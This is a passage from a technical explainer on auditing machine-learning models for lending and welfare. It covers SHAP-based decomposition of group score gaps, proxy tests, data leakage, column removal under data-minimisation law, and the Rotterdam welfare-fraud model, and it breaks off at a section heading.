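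An overall figure can hide a disparity in one part of the business. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) cites a study of US mortgage data in which a random forest looked fair overall but was unfair for large loans. The comparison is therefore worth repeating for each loan size or product.

### Dividing the gap among the inputs

SHAP values make the division simple because, together with the background average, they add up to each person's prediction. If the analyst averages the predictions within each group and subtracts one average from the other, the background average cancels, leaving

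gap in average score = sum over all inputs of (average SHAP value in one group − average SHAP value in the other)

In a linear model, interventional SHAP values are weights times distances from the background average, so an input's contribution to the gap is

weight × difference between the groups' averages

For Version A this gives

R: 1 × 0.8 = 0.80

D: 0.4 × (−0.1) = −0.04

total: 0.76

The residence index accounts for more than the whole gap, and the debt ratio narrows it slightly. In Version B, each of the four residence columns contributes 0.20, and the contributions still add up to 0.80.

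R's contribution to the gap happens to equal its bar in the SHAP graph, but they measure different things. If the two groups had the same average index, R would contribute nothing, and its bar would still be about 0.80.

But equal averages don't guarantee equal decisions. Suppose both groups average 0 on both inputs, but the index has a standard deviation of 1.2 in the minority and 0.75 in the majority. The average scores are equal, yet the lender refuses about 21% of the minority and 12% of the majority, because more of the minority have extreme scores. To find the source of the difference in refusal rates, the analyst can calculate SHAP values for the decision, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The contributions then add up to that difference.

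Begley and colleagues get the same division with a different method. They divide each prediction by the share of people in that person's group, make the result negative for one of the groups, and apply the Shapley formula. Averaging the resulting values over everyone gives the difference between the groups' average SHAP values. A model's owner can shift the contributions from sex to its proxies, as the penalty on sex did, but can't reduce their total without reducing the gap.

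### Where a contribution comes from

An input's large contribution shows where the gap enters the model, but the input may not be at fault. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* simulates 10,000 loan applicants in which men and women are equally likely to default, so any gap must come from errors in the data. It adds different errors, trains a boosted tree model each time and divides the gap in average score among the inputs.

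| Error in the data | Women's predicted risk compared with men's | Main contributors to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | About the same | None |
| Women's income under-reported | Higher | Reported income |
| Women's late payments under-reported | Lower | Late payments |
| Women's defaults under-reported | About the same | None |
| Women's defaults under-reported, and the model has a shopping score correlated with sex | Lower | Shopping score |
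| As above, with women's job history also under-reported | About the same | Shopping score and job history, in opposite directions |

Under-reporting women's defaults made no difference at first because none of the model's inputs carried information about sex. Once the inputs included a proxy for sex, the model could learn the bias in the outcomes. With two errors, the overall gap disappeared, but some individuals were still disadvantaged. A woman who didn't shop at the brand didn't benefit from the shopping score and still had an incomplete job history.

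The SHAP example then adds sex to the model as a diagnostic. The shopping score's contribution moves entirely to sex, while job history's contribution does not change. This indicates that the shopping score reflected biased outcomes and that job history itself contained the other error.

That conclusion depends on knowing that men and women default at the same rate. In real data, the sex column would also pick up any real difference in defaults. The manual page describes a similar limit for income, because the division looks the same whether women earn less or their income is under-reported. To tell which is true, the analyst has to check other records, such as payslips.

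### Removing or shuffling an input

Another approach is to see how the gap changes without the input. Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, define

fairness importance = size of the gap without the input − size of the gap with it

A negative score means the input widens the gap. In Version A, removing R and retraining leaves a gap of −0.04, so R scores 0.04 − 0.76 = −0.72. Removing D leaves a gap of 0.80, so D scores +0.04.

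Little and colleagues also propose shuffling the column instead of removing it, but they retrain the model after the shuffle. An auditor who wants to describe a model already in use should shuffle without retraining. The difference matters when inputs are correlated:

| Input | Contribution by SHAP | Gap left after shuffling, same model | Gap left after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| R in Version A | 0.80 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
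| D in either version | −0.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Each residence column in Version B | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

As with refit importance, removing one residence column from Version B shows no effect, because the other three take over.

Little and colleagues tested their scores on 1,000 simulated cases with ten inputs. Five inputs affected the outcome, and two of those were higher on average in the protected group. Both kinds of score were strongly negative for those two, as they should be.

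The experiments on real data used 2,000 small random forests, each trained on a random fifth of the people and a random fifth of the columns. Each column's score comes from comparing the gap in the forests that lack it with the gap across all the forests, which requires no extra training. Many of the forests that lack a column also lack its close substitutes, which should make redundancy less of a problem. But the scores describe a collection of small models, which may behave differently from the one a lender uses.

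On census data for 45,222 people, the value "husband" widened the gap between men and women the most. Weekly working hours also widened it, but removing them would make the model less accurate. On data about 1,000 German borrowers, the length and size of the loan improved accuracy without widening the gap.

The *Rank Graduation* metric applies the idea of removing inputs to prediction errors. It ranks everyone by the size of their error, adds up each group's errors along the ranking and compares the resulting curves. A score of 1 means that the curves are identical. The score is hard to interpret when the groups differ in size. If one group makes up 90% of the people and the other 10%, the paper's formulas give an expected score of about

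1 − (0.9 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.6

even when the errors are unrelated to group. The paper's significance test corrects for group size, so it is a better guide than the score to whether a disparity exists.

### Testing whether a contribution could be chance

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues added confidence intervals to the division of a gap. They used the same kind of census data, covering 48,842 people, and a four-input model that combined five classifiers. They compared how often the model correctly identified people who earned over $50,000 among men and among women.

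They report a gap of 0.482, but this is in units of a random classifier's success rate, which they set at 0.5. The actual gap is therefore 24 percentage points. Converted in the same way, the Shapley contributions are:

| Input | Contribution to the gap (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 18 to 25 |
| Weekly hours | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Years of education | 3 | −2 to 8 |
| Marital status | −15 | −22 to −8 |
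| Total | 24 | 20 to 28 |

Only education's contribution could plausibly be zero. Adjusting the model's decisions to equalise its error rates reduced the gap to about 2 points, and none of the contributions then differed significantly from zero. Computing the intervals took 8 minutes for five ways of sharing credit, while resampling the data 1,000 times took more than an hour for each.

Marital status narrows the gap here, but it was a major contributor to the gap in the model that Begley and colleagues studied. Both results can be right, because Begley and colleagues compared predictions for all men and women, using a model with more inputs, while Amri-Jouidel and colleagues compared only high earners. Whether an input widens or narrows the gap depends on which gap the analyst measures and which other inputs the model has. With correlated inputs, it can also depend on the training seed.

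### The equal-treatment test

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, look for differences that cancel out in the predictions. Their test works as follows:

1. Compute every person's SHAP values, leaving out the protected attribute.
2. Train a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from those values.
3. Test the inspector on new people and record its AUC, the chance that it scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5.

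If the SHAP values are unrelated to group, so are the predictions, because each prediction is a constant plus the sum of its SHAP values. But the predictions can be unrelated to group even when the SHAP values aren't, because one input can raise a group's scores while another lowers them by the same amount.

The researchers applied the test to models trained on US census data and compared racial groups. They also tried to predict a person's racial group from the models' outputs alone.

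| Prediction task | Groups compared | AUC from predictions | AUC from SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Asian and "other" | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Employment | Black and "other" | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Long commute | Asian and Black | 0.50 | 0.68 |

In the commuting model, the predictions reveal almost nothing about whether someone is Asian or Black, but the reasons behind those predictions reveal more. When groups were assigned at random in the income task, the inspector's AUC was 0.501.

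Mougan and colleagues say that a model that passes this test achieves "equal treatment", but the term is too strong because a model can fail while applying the same formula to everyone. Version A does this, and an inspector would still reach an AUC of about 0.73 because the groups live in different neighbourhoods. A model based only on debt would also fail if one group had more debt. A high AUC is a reason to find out which inputs differ and why, but it doesn't prove that the model treats anyone unfairly.

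The inspector also has to be flexible enough. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* includes an example in which two inputs, x1 and x2, are each randomly 0 or 1, and the model predicts x1 − x2. People belong to one group if their two values match and to the other if they don't.

Each input's SHAP values look the same in both groups, so comparing them one input at a time reveals no difference. But everyone in the matching group gets a prediction of 0, while everyone in the other group gets 1 or −1. A lender that refused anyone scoring above 0.5 would refuse half of one group and nobody in the other. Logistic regression, the researchers' main inspector, would miss this because it only takes a weighted sum of the SHAP values, but a decision tree could detect it.

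### Testing the main contributors as proxies

After finding the inputs that contribute most to the gap, the analyst can check how well each one predicts group membership. In the lending example, R alone separates the minority from the majority with an AUC of about 0.73.

Because an average measure like this can miss a value that identifies only a few people, Sharma's test, from November 2026, looks for the most revealing part of each input. It computes the group's share among people with each value, or within each range of a numerical input, and compares the highest share with a threshold:

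threshold = B × s / (1 − s + B × s)

Here s is the group's share of the whole dataset, and B is how many times more common a value must be inside the group than outside it. Sharma uses B = 19 for illustration. The threshold is then 95% for a group that makes up half of the data and 38% for one that makes up 3.1%, so a value can trigger the test for a small group without occurring almost entirely within that group.

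Sharma applied the test to the UCI Adult data, a widely used extract from the US census. To allow for chance, the test counts a value as a proxy only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the share reaches the threshold.

| Value | Group | Group's share of everyone | Threshold | Group's share among people with the value | Proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | Men | 66.8% | 97.5% | 100% | Yes |
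| Wife | Women | 33.2% | 90.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Works in a private household | Women | 33.2% | 90.4% | 94.2% | Yes |
| From Japan | Asian-Pacific Islander | 3.1% | 37.9% | 57.6% | Yes |
| From the Dominican Republic | "Other" race | 0.8% | 13.7% | 20.4% | Yes |
| Married and living with spouse | Men | 66.8% | 97.5% | 88.9% | No |

Only 242 people worked in private households, so working in one has a correlation of 0.09 with being a woman and an AUC of 0.50. Mutual information, another average measure, even ranks "from the United States" above "from China" as a predictor of being Asian-Pacific Islander, because people from the United States are less likely to be Asian-Pacific Islander and there are far more of them.

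The test also has the opposite weakness, because it misses inputs that reveal a little about many people. In the table, it does not flag marital status as a proxy for sex, although marital status contributed heavily to the gap that Begley and colleagues found. It would also miss R, which accounts for the entire gap in the lending example. About 83% of the tenth of applicants with the highest residence index belong to the minority, below the 95% threshold. A lower B would catch R, but Sharma leaves that choice to the lender.

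Several inputs can also together reveal a person's group when none does alone. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure this by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other inputs and recording its AUC. In experiments on seven datasets, they strengthened or removed proxies, deleted members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, and changed some of that group's good outcomes to bad ones. Strong proxies combined with biased outcomes were far more harmful than too few group members. This agrees with the SHAP simulation, where biased default records did no harm until the model had a proxy.

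A third kind of test asks whether an input predicts the outcome only because of its link with the group. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes how to add the protected attribute to a regression and see whether the input's weight changes. Suppose belonging to the minority adds 0.5 to recorded arrears by itself, perhaps because the lender records late payments more strictly for them, and R has a true weight of 0.9. Without a column for group, the regression gives R a weight of

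0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.0

where 0.2 is the covariance of R with group membership. Adding the column lowers R's weight to 0.9, so a tenth of its apparent predictive power came from its link with the group. If the weight stays at 1.0, R predicts arrears equally well among people of the same group. The paper suggests that this test could help insurers to meet a New York requirement to show that their inputs don't serve as proxies that lead to unlawful discrimination.

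Estimated race data can undermine any of these tests. If the lender infers race from addresses, a residence index will seem related to race partly because both come from the same address. Sharma warns that his method for correcting estimation errors fails in this case. It would be sounder to test R with a survey in which applicants state their own race.

### Removing, adjusting or keeping a proxy

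An input can be both a proxy for a protected attribute and a good predictor, and there is no agreed rule for handling such inputs. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) proposes legal tests of whether an input can stand in for a protected attribute and whether the model uses it that way. It stresses that these tests cover only the clearest cases of direct discrimination, and that a model that meets neither can still discriminate directly. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews, found that lenders differ widely in how they test for discrimination and search for less discriminatory models. It also found that inspections by regulators were the strongest motivation for this work.

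According to Sharma, lenders typically remove inputs they identify as proxies. This is easy to explain to a regulator and prevents the model from using those columns. But it may not reduce the gap, because other inputs can stand in for the removed one, as marital status did for sex. It can also make predictions worse for everyone. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* instead proposes comparing whole models and, when two are equally accurate, using the one whose inputs have less total power as proxies. The hardest cases, where accuracy differs, remain open for now, and the paper suggests that lawmakers gradually develop limits on proxy power.

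Sharma argues for changing the input so that it reveals less about group membership but still helps prediction. A simple version would cap the length of an applicant's credit history, so that very long histories no longer identify older people. His own method trains a model to add a correction to each person's value for that input, based on their other inputs. It uses the protected attribute during training but not when scoring applicants.

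One test of the method used Californian census data, where people without a high-school diploma were disproportionately likely to be in the category "some other race". Removing education lowered the AUC for predicting high income from 0.896 to 0.887. Adjusting education with a small neural network instead preserved between 51% and 89% of that difference, depending on the strength of the adjustment.

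| Version of the education column | Highest share of "some other race" at any level | Gain in AUC over removal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 0.010 |
| Mild adjustment | 24% | 0.009 |
| Moderate adjustment | 16% | 0.008 |
| Strong adjustment | 14% | 0.005 |
| Removed | 11% | 0 |

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Education counted as a proxy only because Sharma lowered B from 19 to 3 for this test, and he doesn't report whether the adjustment narrowed the gap in predicted income. The other inputs together can still reveal race. Adjusted values are also harder to explain to an applicant. Sharma notes that the method's legality is unsettled. His employer funded the work and has applied for patents on the method.

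One option is to **keep the input**, as lenders already do with credit scores. If groups really differ in how often they repay, an accurate model will reflect that difference, and weakening its inputs will cause more wrong decisions. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues add that narrowing a gap doesn't always help the worse-off group. If income raises acceptance rates for both sexes but more for men, giving it less weight lowers both rates. But an input's predictive power may come from biased records, and there is no natural limit on which inputs count as accurate enough to keep.

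Lenders also have options between full use and removal. In Version A, reducing the weight of R has these effects:

| Weight of R | Gap in average score | Rise in average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 0 | −0.04 | 1.00 |

Halving the weight closes about half of the gap and loses a quarter as much accuracy as removing the proxy would. Real models can have a similar pattern. With one fairness method that Begley and colleagues tested on the census data, accuracy was 84.7% when the gap was 0.10 and 83.3% when it was 0.01. A lender that claims it must keep a proxy at full weight should therefore show how much accuracy its model would lose at intermediate weights.

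Before making that trade, the lender should check whether the proxy's contribution comes from faulty records, since correcting them can both improve accuracy and narrow the gap. It should then look for a more direct measure of what the proxy stands for. If R predicts arrears because some neighbourhoods have more insecure jobs, the lender could ask applicants about their employment contracts. A minority applicant with a permanent job would then no longer get a worse score because her neighbours have insecure jobs. Average scores might still differ if the minority has fewer permanent jobs, but the remaining gap would reflect applicants' own circumstances, which is much easier to justify than a penalty for where they live.

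## Deciding whether an input is unnecessary

A lender that starts asking applicants about their employment contracts has to decide whether it still needs the residence index. The same decision comes up for any column that costs money, intrudes on applicants' privacy or has a short bar in the importance graph. The bar alone can't settle it, because some columns with tall bars should go and some with short bars should stay. Four kinds of column deserve suspicion:

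| Kind | Example | Usual bar | Error on past data after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | A column of random digits | Near zero on new data, but sometimes tall for impurity importance | Unchanged or slightly lower |
| Redundant | R3 in Version B | Any length, depending on how the model divides the weight | Unchanged while a substitute remains |
| Accidental | A record number or timestamp | Near zero, unless it reveals how someone assembled the data | Higher if it does |
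| Leaking | The number of reminder letters sent to a borrower | Often the tallest | Higher, sometimes by a lot |

A leaking input is one recorded after the outcome or because of it. "Leakage" also covers mistakes in splitting and preparing data, such as letting test cases into the training set. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compares these mistakes. Removing a leaking column makes the model look worse on past data, so an analyst has to look for leaks before running any removal tests.

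### Leaking and accidental columns

Suppose the lender's table includes L, the number of reminder letters, rescaled so that it equals the borrower's arrears plus a small error with variance 0.1. If the noise in arrears has variance 0.25, the best linear model is about 0.29R + 0.11D + 0.71L. Its permutation importances are:

| Input | Model without L | Model with L |
|---|---|---|
| R | 2.00 | 0.16 |
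| D | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| L | – | 1.54 |

The letters (L) reduce the squared error on past borrowers from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing them and retraining would raise the error by 0.18, whereas removing debt (D) would raise it by 0.16, so the letters would pass a removal test. But no new applicant has received a letter yet. If the software fills the empty column with its average, the squared error on new applicants is 0.84, more than three times that of the model without L. The leak also makes a bias check misleading, because the bar for R shrinks to a twelfth of its length even though R and D are the only inputs that can distinguish new applicants.

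Hospital research has a well-documented version of this mistake. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used data on 422,534 admissions to predict which patients would die in hospital. Their models' only inputs were diagnostic billing codes, which staff finalise after discharge. The AUC was 0.97 to 0.98, better than that of published models with many more kinds of input. The code for a do-not-resuscitate order ranked first in importance for boosted trees and second for a random forest, behind the code for palliative care. On the first day of a stay, a doctor trying to predict deaths would have neither code.

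The researchers then reviewed 100 published studies based on two versions of the same database. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current admission, 37 used these codes, despite a warning against this in the database's documentation.

Some leaks are hard to recognise from a column's name. A superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th in importance for the boosted trees, perhaps because doctors record such minor problems only when a patient is otherwise stable. An implausibly high score is another sign of a leak. In *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), models that predicted which students would drop out scored a perfect 1.00 on F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The inputs included current enrolment status and a graduation flag. Without those columns, the score was about 0.94.

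A column can also be misleading because of how the data was put together. *Breast Cancer Identification* (Perlich, Melville and colleagues, 2008) describes a contest to detect cancer in breast scans, which the paper's team won partly by using the patient number. Among the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, 36% had cancer, compared with 1% and 1.7% in the two higher ranges. The organisers had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases. Adding the number range raised the model's score from 0.0834 to 0.0882, out of a possible 0.1. The pattern also held in the contest's test data, so testing on unseen patients didn't expose it.

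Deleting the patient number would not have solved the problem. Using only suspicious spots that were not cancer, the researchers could still use the other 117 columns to identify patients whose numbers were in the lowest range, with an AUC of 0.865. Any model could therefore partly infer which batch a patient came from, and so how likely she was to have cancer.

Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) argue in *Medical Data Mining* that even a patient number can be a legitimate input. If patients received certain numbers because they had cancer, the number leaks the outcome. But if the numbers reflect regions with different cancer rates, the information is legitimate, though a region column would be a better way to supply it.

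Their rule for avoiding leaks is to fix the moment of prediction and use only what was known by then. This is hard because organisations keep updating their records. In one of the team's projects, a model predicted which companies would buy IBM products from the text of their websites. The website text dated from after the purchases, and some of it named the products the company had already bought. Ramadan and colleagues recommend going by the time when the system stored each value, since other timestamps can be misleading. A lender would similarly rebuild each past application as it looked on the day of the decision.

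### Random columns as a yardstick

Once the leaks are gone, the analyst can look for irrelevant columns. These rarely have an importance of exactly zero, so it helps to know how long a bar can get by luck. Sinha, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *When Features Beat Noise*, measure this with random columns:

1. Add several columns of random values to the data.
2. Draw a random sample of rows, with replacement, and train a model on it.
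3. Compute the importance of every column and find the longest bar among the random ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Keep the real columns that beat the longest random bar consistently enough to pass a significance test, corrected for the number of columns tested.

When a useless column is compared with k random columns, each of the k + 1 columns is equally likely to have the longest bar, so the useless column has a 1/(k + 1) chance of beating all the random ones in any one round. With four random columns and 25 rounds, it would win five rounds on average. Adding more random columns makes the test stricter, so fewer useless columns pass, but some weak but useful columns also fail.

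But the rounds all reuse the same borrowers, so they are not independent evidence. A useless column that happens to match the outcome in this table will tend to win round after round. Passing the test is therefore a reason to examine a column further, and the final decision should rest on new data.

The formula also holds only if the random columns are comparable with the real one. Impurity importance favours columns with many distinct values, so a column with few, such as sex, may score below a column of random numbers for that reason alone. Boruta, an older method that *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) uses to check whether official funding criteria matter, makes its random columns by shuffling the real ones. But it compares every real column with the highest-scoring shuffled column, so some of the problem remains. Ewald and colleagues describe an alternative that shuffles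 the outcome, retrains the model many times and compares each column's real bar with the bars that column gets when there is nothing to predict.

None of these tests reliably identifies redundant columns. Each residence column in Version B has a permutation importance of 0.125, well above that of random noise, yet the lender can drop any one of them without hurting the model's performance.

Software can also choose a set of columns automatically. In *SelectArena*, Schäfer, Matus and colleagues (2026) compared 15 selection methods on 71 real datasets and found that none was best on every criterion. Methods that add or remove columns step by step were slow, gave unstable selections and predicted poorly, though each had only an hour per task, which may have hurt their results. The most balanced method was the F-test, which checks how well each column predicts the outcome on its own. It would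 keep all four residence columns, since each predicts arrears equally well. The F-test is a quick way to make a shortlist, but it can't show what the lender would lose by deleting columns.

### Removing columns and retraining

To find that out, the lender has to delete columns and train new models:

1. Choose the largest acceptable rise in error before seeing any results.
2. List the candidates, including columns that look irrelevant, closely related columns and columns that are expensive or intrusive.
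3. Remove each candidate alone, retrain, and compare the new model with the full one on the same unseen cases.
4. Remove related candidates together and repeat the comparison.
5. Calculate the uncertainty of each difference, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
6. Compare the errors and decisions separately for each group of people.
7. Test the final set of columns on cases that played no part in choosing it, because the column that looks most useless among 20 partly owes its position to luck.

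For Version B, the results are:

| Columns removed | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|
| R1 | 0 |
| R1 and R2 | 0 |
| R1, R2 and R3 | 0 |
| All four residence columns | 1.00 |
| Debt ratio | 0.16 |
| All five columns | 1.16 |

The lender should delete one residence column, retrain the model and test the others again before deleting more. Removing any one of the four alone doesn't lower accuracy, so testing them only once could lead the lender to delete them all. After three deletions, removing the last residence column lowers accuracy by 1.0 percentage points, so it stays. The lender has no accuracy-related reason to prefer any of the four, so it can keep the cheapest.

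When columns are only near-copies, small losses can add up. Suppose arrears depend on the true residence index, and each supplier measures it with its own independent error of variance 0.1. With m suppliers, the part of the index that the model can't recover has variance

0.1 / (0.1 + m)

This is 0.024 with four suppliers, 0.032 with three and 0.048 with two. Dropping the first supplier lowers the model's performance by 0.008, and dropping the second lowers it by 0.015. If the limit is 0.02, both steps pass when the lender compares each new model with the previous one, but together they lower performance by 0.023. The lender should therefore compare every reduced model with the original.

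### How certain the difference has to be

A test with too few cases can make a useful column look unnecessary. Suppose a column has a weight of 0.1, so removing it raises the squared error by 0.01, and the noise in arrears has variance 0.25. For each borrower, the analyst subtracts the full model's squared error from the reduced model's. These differences have a standard deviation of about 0.10, which gives these 95% intervals for the average:

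| Test cases | Interval for the rise in error |
|---|---|
| 50 | −0.018 to 0.038 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 to 0.013 |

With 50 cases, the rise isn't significantly different from zero, but it could be well above the limit of 0.02. With 5,000 cases, the rise is clearly above zero but also clearly below the limit, so the lender can drop the column. A column can therefore be dropped when the whole interval lies below the limit, but not just because the interval includes zero.

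In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) removed columns in stages from a US health survey with 442,067 respondents. They used ten kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, to predict which respondents had ever had a heart attack.

| Columns available | AUC across the ten models |
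|---|---|
| All 39 | 0.891 to 0.893 |
| 37, without a previous heart disease diagnosis or chest scan | 0.840 to 0.844 |
| 15 that people can report without a clinician | 0.818 to 0.823 |

The first two columns removed tend to follow a diagnosis, so the researchers considered them leaks. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, far more than the variation of 0.002 to 0.003 between training runs. The drop was similar across all ten models, so it reflects the information in the columns rather than a quirk of one algorithm. Removing the next 22 columns lowered the AUC by only about 0.02 in total. Whether that difference justifies asking people for 22 more items depends on what the model is for and can't be determined from the AUC.

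### What data protection law requires

For personal data, keeping an unneeded column can also be unlawful. The data minimisation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), this prohibits collecting as much data as possible in case it proves useful later. In *SoK*, a review of data minimisation in machine learning, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) quote a similar Californian rule that collection must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate". They add that fines for violations have reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

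There is no agreed way to test compliance by removing inputs and retraining. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) points out that auditors usually don't know which inputs a model needs, and proposes counting the inputs the model still uses. Staab and colleagues call the number of features a naive measure of privacy risk because it ignores correlations. For example, in Version B, dropping three residence columns cuts the count from five to two, but the lender still knows exactly as much about every applicant.

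Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, turn the principle into an optimisation problem. The aim is to remove as many values as possible while keeping

error after removal − error before removal ≤ α

where α is the largest acceptable loss. The method can delete individual values, so it may keep one customer's age and another's income. On data about a bank's marketing calls, it kept only 18.75% of the values and lost 2% in accuracy.

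The privacy gain was smaller than that figure suggests. The researchers estimated the missing values from the remaining ones and from patterns in other people's data. Correlations that let a model do without a value can also let an intruder reconstruct it, and the researchers conclude that minimisation as the law describes it may not provide the privacy people expect. *Algorithmic Data Minimization for Machine Learning over Internet-of-Things Data Streams* (2025) therefore removes columns that both reveal information about users and add little accuracy.

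A removal test is better at showing that a column is unnecessary than that it is necessary. If a lender can drop a column without making its predictions worse for anyone, it will struggle to argue that it needs the column. But a column that improves accuracy slightly may still be out of proportion to the purpose. For example, a lender could probably predict arrears a little better with applicants' medical records, but few people would accept that as a reason to collect them.

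The test also requires the data that the lender may have no right to collect. The lender can limit this problem by running a pilot in which a few thousand volunteers supply the extra item, then no longer asking for it if the model doesn't improve enough.

### Who decides how much accuracy is enough

Neither the GDPR principle nor the Californian rule specifies a value for α. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) notes that legal texts leave room for interpretation and that machine learning systems typically have no direct way to measure necessity. Staab and colleagues find the legal wording hard to apply, for example when keeping much more data would make a model slightly more accurate. They call for benchmarks that correspond to legal ideas such as proportionality.

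In practice, the lender decides first, and a regulator or court may overrule it. The lender has an interest in setting α close to zero, since it gains from every improvement in accuracy while applicants lose privacy. The usual framing doesn't correct this. Schäfer and colleagues describe selection as finding the most useful set of columns whose total cost stays within a budget. If the lender counts only suppliers' fees as costs, a free but intrusive column will always seem worth keeping.

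The lender should therefore write down its limit and its reasons before testing. It should state the limit in terms that outsiders can weigh against the intrusion, such as the number of extra good borrowers refused and bad loans made per 1,000 applications. "A rise of 0.02 in squared error" means little to a regulator or an applicant.

### When the average hides a minority

A limit on the average error can also permit serious harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of applicants have a record of paying rent on time, and their arrears are 1.0 lower than their neighbourhood and debts would suggest. Removing the rent column and retraining raises the average squared error by

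0.02 × 0.98 × 1.0² = 0.0196

which is just within the limit of 0.02. For the 2%, the squared error rises by 0.96. If their neighbourhoods and debts are like everyone else's and the lender refuses anyone with predicted arrears above 1.0, their refusal rate rises from about 3% to 18%. They would repay as well as before, but the model could no longer tell them apart from other applicants.

A test set of 5,000 would include about 100 of these people. With the noise used above, the 95% interval for the rise in their squared error would run from about 0.77 to 1.15, so the separate comparison in step 6 would easily detect it. Detecting smaller effects, or effects in rarer groups, requires more cases, and the lender may have to collect extra data on the group before it can safely delete an input.

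Removing a protected attribute can have mixed effects too. In the health survey, one model detected 75.4% of women's past heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tried deleting every part of the model that used sex, without retraining it, and compared this with keeping sex and setting a separate threshold for each group. The averages over five runs were:

| Version | Gap in detection between men and women | Healthy people correctly cleared |
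|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.8 points | 67.9% |
| All uses of sex deleted | 4.3 points | 64.8% |
| Sex kept, with separate thresholds | 1.3 points | 66.3% |

Removing sex from the inputs narrowed the gap, but using separate thresholds for men and women narrowed it further and caused fewer false alarms. Separate thresholds make sense for medical screening, but a lender that used them would be treating applicants differently because of their sex, which credit law restricts.

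The lender would do better to make the rent question optional, and explain whom it helps, than to keep or delete the column for everyone. Ganesh and colleagues argue that information that is useless for one loan applicant may be crucial for another. If the question were optional, applicants with a good rent record could answer it, and the other 98% would not have to hand over data that has little effect on their own predictions. The lender would have to check that the model doesn't penalise people for leaving the answer blank.

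## Two city welfare models examined

Rotterdam and Amsterdam gave journalists access to their models for choosing which welfare recipients to investigate. Few lenders or governments let outsiders run their models. Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs, including age and sex, while Amsterdam's had 15, none of which was a protected attribute.

### What Rotterdam handed over

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people a year. From 2017 to 2021, it used a model to give each recipient a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that they were breaking the benefit rules. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the first version. The people with the highest scores, about 1,000 in an average year, faced an investigation, which could range from a check of their bank statements to a home visit.

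The model consisted of 500 boosted trees, each with up to nine questions. The page *rotterdam risk scores*, about a public reconstruction of the model, shows one tree with questions about how old people were when they had their first child and how many days they have lived at their address. One path through it ends at the value 0.0066. The software combines 500 such values into the final score.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, spent nearly two years obtaining the material. It had sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), and no other city agreed to share its code. Rotterdam refused to release the training data but sent a web page of histograms, and the page's source code turned out to contain the real rows, without names.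 Each item made a different check possible:

| Material | What the journalists could do with it |
|---|---|
| List of inputs with their relative importance | See what the model received and which inputs ranked highest |
| Trained model | Score any record, real or altered |
| Training data on 12,707 people | Compare real groups, and count how many people each group contained |
| Outcomes of past investigations (refused) | Compare error rates between groups |

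### Age at the top of the list

Age ranked first on the city's list, with nearly three times the importance of the second-ranked input. Lighthouse Reports' methodology doesn't name the measure used to rank the inputs. If it was gain, age's lead over a yes-or-no input such as sex could have been partly an artefact, because age has many more distinct values.

The journalists tested the trained model by giving everyone in the data the same age and recording the average score, then repeating this for ages ten years apart. The average ranged from 0.45 to 0.559, more than five times the difference they found for sex. The test also showed that scores rose as age decreased, while the list did not show the direction of the effect.

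Another problem was that the training data underrepresented people under 27. They make up 6.93% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative dataset of this size would have included about 880 of them, but this one had 52. If half of those 52 had broken a rule, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 36% to 64%, compared with 47% to 53% for 880 people.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a copy of an article by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, calls the sample so small that it was "effectively useless". This is fair for the scores of people under 27, but the sample's size doesn't explain why age ranked first. Scores fell with age across the whole range, and 99.6% of the training data came from people aged 27 or over, so this group must account for most of age's importance. The importance ranking would probably have been much the same if the model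 had scored the youngest recipients arbitrarily.

The way people entered the training data could also have created false patterns. Some came from random checks, others from anonymous tips or from campaigns aimed at one group, such as all the men in a postcode. If tips uncovered more violations than random checks, and more of the tips concerned women, the model would learn to associate women with violations even if men broke the rules just as often. Sex would then get a bar in an importance graph, but the graph couldn't show that the selection method had produced it.

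### Twenty columns about Dutch

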